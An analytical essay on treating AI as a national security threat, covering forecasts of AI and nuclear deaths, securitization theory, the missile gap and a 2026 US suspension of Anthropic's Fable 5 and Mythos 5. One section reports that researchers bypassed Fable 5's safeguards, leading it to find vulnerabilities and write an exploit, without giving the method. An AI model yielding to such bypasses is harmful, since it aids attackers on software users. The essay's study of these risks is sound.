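The tournament's estimates are detailed enough to test, with real forecasts, whether AI's small chance of extreme harm outweighs a likelier nuclear catastrophe. Let c be the chance of a catastrophe, including extinction, and e the chance of extinction. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, and that extinction kills all 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is then

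(c − e) × 800 million + e × 8 billion

The superforecasters' median forecasts imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and about 37 million from nuclear weapons. AI's total is higher, even though they consider a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, because over two-thirds of AI's expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance that it causes human extinction.

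| Assumptions | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 37 million | 44 million |
| The same, but AI extinction has a 0.225% chance | 37 million | 33 million |
| The same as the first row, but a nuclear catastrophe kills 20% of people | 69 million | 44 million |
| AI specialists' medians for AI, superforecasters' for nuclear weapons | 37 million | 312 million |

AI ranks above nuclear weapons only if the chance of extinction from AI is at least about 0.28%. The 78 superforecasters who answered FRI's later survey had a median of 0.225%, so leaving out those who didn't answer would put nuclear weapons first. The difference between 0.38% and 0.225% is tiny compared with the effect of asking members of the public for odds instead of percentages. The superforecasters' figures are not precise enough to rank AI above or below nuclear weapons.

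In Amodei's thought experiment, however, powerful AI has already arrived, so the closest figures are those conditional on AGI by 2070. On that condition, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%. Extinction alone would then account for 80 million expected deaths, more than twice the nuclear total in the first row. Even forecasters who doubted that AI was this century's main danger gave estimates that would rank it first once AGI existed, unless AGI also made nuclear war much more likely or they were wrong about the 1%.

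## What follows from treating AI as a national security threat

A person can think AI is dangerous and still not want security officials in charge of it. Road accidents, for example, kill more than a million people a year, but nobody asks intelligence agencies to prevent them. When a government calls something a national security threat, it changes who decides what to do, how much they must explain and which laws they can use. With AI, those changes could help or do harm whether or not Amodei exaggerates the danger.

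### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, the process begins when someone with authority declares that something people value, usually the state, faces an immediate threat to its survival. The theorists call this declaration a "securitizing move", and it succeeds if the relevant audience, such as the public or other leaders, accepts it. Leaders can then take emergency measures outside the normal rules.

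The theorists argue that the size of a danger does not determine how governments treat it. Traffic kills far more people than terrorism, but after September 2001 governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars.

The theory also explains why secrecy, urgency and exceptional powers tend to occur together. If a country's survival is at stake, consultation may take too long, a published explanation may help the enemy, and ordinary legal limits seem less important than survival. All of this is reasonable in a real emergency, but people also need consultation, publication and legal challenge to find out whether an emergency is real.

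The attempt to have AI treated as a security threat has half succeeded in Washington. Trump's officials see AI as vital to national security, but they mostly fear losing the lead to China. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that the impulse to treat AI as a security matter is global, but that each government acts on it through its own institutions and habits.

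### What the label can provide

Some critics of the theory want more securitization. They argue that climate change, for example, is so serious that governments should treat it as an emergency and spend accordingly. People can make the same case for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the American government, has a budget of $10 million, and that a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn more than that. Governments spend far more than this on things they regard as security threats.

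Security agencies also have abilities that other regulators lack. An AI company cannot easily defend its models against a foreign intelligence service on its own, because it doesn't know what that service is planning. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon requires people who know how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret.

Rival governments may also find it easier to talk about a shared danger once both regard it as a security matter. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so the two governments set up a direct link in 1963. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi, the only people who could have made such a commitment, reached a narrow agreement that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

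None of these benefits strictly requires emergency powers. Congress could give CAISI a hundred times its present budget through an ordinary spending bill. Supporters of the label are betting that politicians won't act until they are frightened.

### How it can make things worse

Security measures often provoke the danger they are meant to reduce, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself can look as if it is preparing to attack, so its neighbours arm too. Ferguson thinks this already applies to AI. He argues that Mythos and American talk of AI dominance give Beijing rational grounds to fear a cyberattack, and that China might respond by taking control of shipping around Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. His timing is speculative, but China could fear an attack even if the United States planned none.

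Racing also weakens regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival and create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The paper finds that the big AI companies, including Anthropic, used the language of national security when advising the government on its AI plans in 2025.

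An administration that treats leading in technology as essential to national security can call any slowdown dangerous. For example, Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have created only a voluntary system for reviewing advanced AI models before release. He postponed it, telling reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, asking some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) criticizes his opposition to slowing down.

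Emergency measures also concentrate power, which Amodei fears AI itself will do. Contracts for secret work, for example, would favour the few companies able to do it. In June Amodei wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that both need checks on their power. He suggested that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments should ban their domestic use. The more seriously security agencies took the threat, the more strongly they would probably resist such limits.

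Treating AI as a national security threat can also draw attention away from ordinary harms. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower focus had benefits, since the institute has since produced some of the best evidence on hacking. But that research does not help people when a faulty program wrongly denies them a loan or a job. Voters also have more immediate concerns. In one poll that Ferguson cites, nearly four-fifths of voters in Republican-leaning states wanted technology companies to be liable if AI harms children.

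### The missile gap

Americans have exaggerated a technological threat before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. The following August, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could deploy 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 new satellites had photographed much of Soviet territory, and the agencies cut their estimate of deployed missiles to between 10 and 25, which was still more than the true number of about four.

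The agencies had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but the first Soviet missile was cumbersome, and the Soviets built few of them while they waited for a better one. Americans did not know the real number, which left room for people with reasons to exaggerate it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles, and the US Air Force, which wanted more of its own, gave the highest estimates. Spy-plane photographs made President Eisenhower doubt that the Soviets were ahead, but he could not use them to reassure the public without revealing the flights.

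The error had lasting effects. Kennedy's government expanded the American arsenal even after it learned the truth, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was the one behind, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up.

This history shows the danger of treating a capability as if someone had already used it. AISI's results show what a model can do on a simulated network, much as the 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce. But AISI publishes its results, so outsiders can point out the lack of defenders and the configuration error. Claims about secret Chinese projects, or about Mythos breaking into classified networks, are much more like the missile gap because almost nobody can check them.

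Intelligence agencies have also underestimated threats. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Discounting every alarming estimate would therefore have failed as badly in 1949 as believing every one did in 1958.

### Whether Anthropic profits from fear

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry, or one company in it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks argued that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that was hurting startups.

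Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many points and preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws. The California law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Startups were also among Anthropic's most important customers, so he thought it made no sense to accuse the company of wanting to harm them.

This is a fairly good answer to the charge about small startups, but not to the suspicion that strict rules would help Anthropic against larger rivals. The testing Amodei proposed in June would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. Companies that let anyone download such models would find it hardest to comply, because they cannot withdraw a model that later fails a test. Anthropic does not release its models this way. But the rules would also restrict Anthropic, and a company can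 sincerely support a law that benefits it.

Some people in the AI industry say it needs better marketing. Amodei rejects this, arguing that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real. His argument can't settle the matter, because it assumes he is right about the risks.

An interested party's warning is weak evidence, but still evidence. For example, a company might have a 90% chance of warning of disaster if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it were not. A listener who put the chance of real danger at 10% before the warning should then raise that estimate to only about 14%. If the company would have warned in either case, the listener should not change the estimate at all.

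In June 2026 the two sides exchanged roles. Sacks called a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards grave, and Anthropic called it minor.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

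Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

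Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks, who by then had left his White House post, said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes him as saying, "Dario refused." Sacks thought the refusal did not fit Anthropic's image as a company devoted to safety.

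Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Using Amazon's method, Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write code that did the same as Fable 5's, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

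The government's legal authority was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely used export control law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Officials can impose such a control by letter, without consulting the public. They had often done this to stop sales of chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. People who use a model over the internet don't receive a copy of it, and export controls have not traditionally covered software that foreigners use remotely. An essay for the Harvard Law Review also raises doubts about whether the order fits the rules, because it targeted the models themselves instead of any particular dangerous output.

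Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the directive nor its reasons, and did not explain why it had singled out one company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the directive. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers worried about how readily the government might intervene again.

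On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

### What eighteen days of controls achieved

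Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious such a bypass is. In their draft, the rating depends on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find it.

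The government obtained these useful results quickly. Lawmakers would have needed months or years to require as much. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the controls did almost nothing to stop attackers, who could have obtained the same help from other models on the day of the order. The controls also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. Rozenshtein notes that a control on foreign nationals could prevent some of the researchers best able to fix a problem from working on it.

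Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor. It says CAISI researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but that claim also comes from the company. Because the government has not published its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it overreacted or Anthropic understated the danger.

The episode also shows that treating AI as a security threat doesn't commit a government to caution. Officials had just weakened a voluntary review when they shut down a model worldwide within three days of its release. The government had no standing rule from which Anthropic or its competitors could have learned what would trigger such an order.

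### Opposite policies from one diagnosis

People who agree that AI is a supreme security threat have proposed incompatible policies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI before anyone else, as Gibbons recounts. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

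The two proposals differ in whom they would protect. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the race, draws on the work of Nathan Sears. In 2023 Sears distinguished defending a nation, which leads to military strength and deterrence, from defending humanity, which leads to cooperation and shared restraint. He argued that national defense repeatedly took priority during the twentieth century, and that governments therefore failed to remove threats to everyone. The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 fits his argument.

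Ferguson tries to reconcile the two. He wants the United States and China to negotiate an arms control agreement and use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading to other countries. He also wants AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The Soviet Union did not want to limit its missiles until it had caught up, but he thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable.

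The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests that a weaker country may refuse an agreement because it fears the agreement will keep it weak. Ferguson's plan would also have to work very fast. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, while Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

In June Amodei defended his earlier preference for transparency rules, the least drastic of these policies, by arguing that rules written too early may miss the most important dangers. He thinks, based on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules, that a fixed list of safety requirements could easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter little.

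| Policy | What its supporters fear most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| National project to build AI first | A rival gets there first | The rival may race harder |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody can control it | Every capable country must comply |
| Arms control between the United States and China | War between them, and criminals with powerful models | Other developers may catch up before the talks end |
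| Limited rules until the evidence is stronger | Premature rules that miss the real dangers | Strong evidence may come too late |

A policy of waiting for evidence works only if legislators can act quickly once they have it, and this has already proved difficult. Amodei moved from supporting transparency to supporting binding rules in five months, and by then he thought governments were at least a year behind.

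### Public safety and resilience

The binding rules Amodei proposed in June treat AI as a matter of public safety, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration. They would require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. If such a law had existed in June, Anthropic would have known what standard Fable 5 had to meet, and officials would have had to apply the same standard to GPT-5.5.

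Ferguson describes several American precedents. In the 1890s Underwriters Laboratories began certifying products privately, and its standards became almost compulsory when insurers and building codes adopted them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear power company joined an institute that inspects its members' plants. He quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who thinks such systems need expert independent assessment, wide participation, real consequences for staying out, and backing from a regulator, insurer or court. The voluntary review that Trump approved in June has no obvious consequences for a company that stays out.

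Nuclear history also suggests that the agency promoting a technology should not regulate its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, the single American agency responsible for nuclear weapons from 1946, later both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the promotion interfered with the regulation, and in 1974 Congress made a separate body the regulator. Lutnick mixed the same two aims when he said that his department had worked with Anthropic both to approve Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

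Some researchers would go further and keep AI out of security politics where possible. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* argues that effective regulation requires handling AI in conventional politics. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns against premature alarm about AI in cybersecurity and recommends studying tangible scenarios first. The 2026 cyber tests have made alarm less premature, but they are also the sort of tangible evidence RUSI wanted.

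People can support resilience measures without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer from AI agents, ordinary criminals and power cuts. Better disease surveillance helps against natural epidemics as well as engineered ones. Such measures rarely alarm a rival, because they don't threaten anyone. But they would do little against a government that used AI to control its own people, or against a system that could outwit the people who maintain the defences.

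Public safety regulation also has gaps. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, but engineered pandemics may be too destructive to learn about in the same way. An American regulator has no power over a Chinese laboratory and can't catch spies who steal a model. Governments will need security agencies for those tasks, even if a civilian body handles the rest.

Officials may also need emergency powers for a model that turns out, after its release, to be far more dangerous than anyone thought. A law could allow a secret order that expires after 30 days unless a court renews it, and require officials to publish their reasons once the developer has fixed the problem. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted within three days in June, and outsiders would now be able to judge whether it was right to act.
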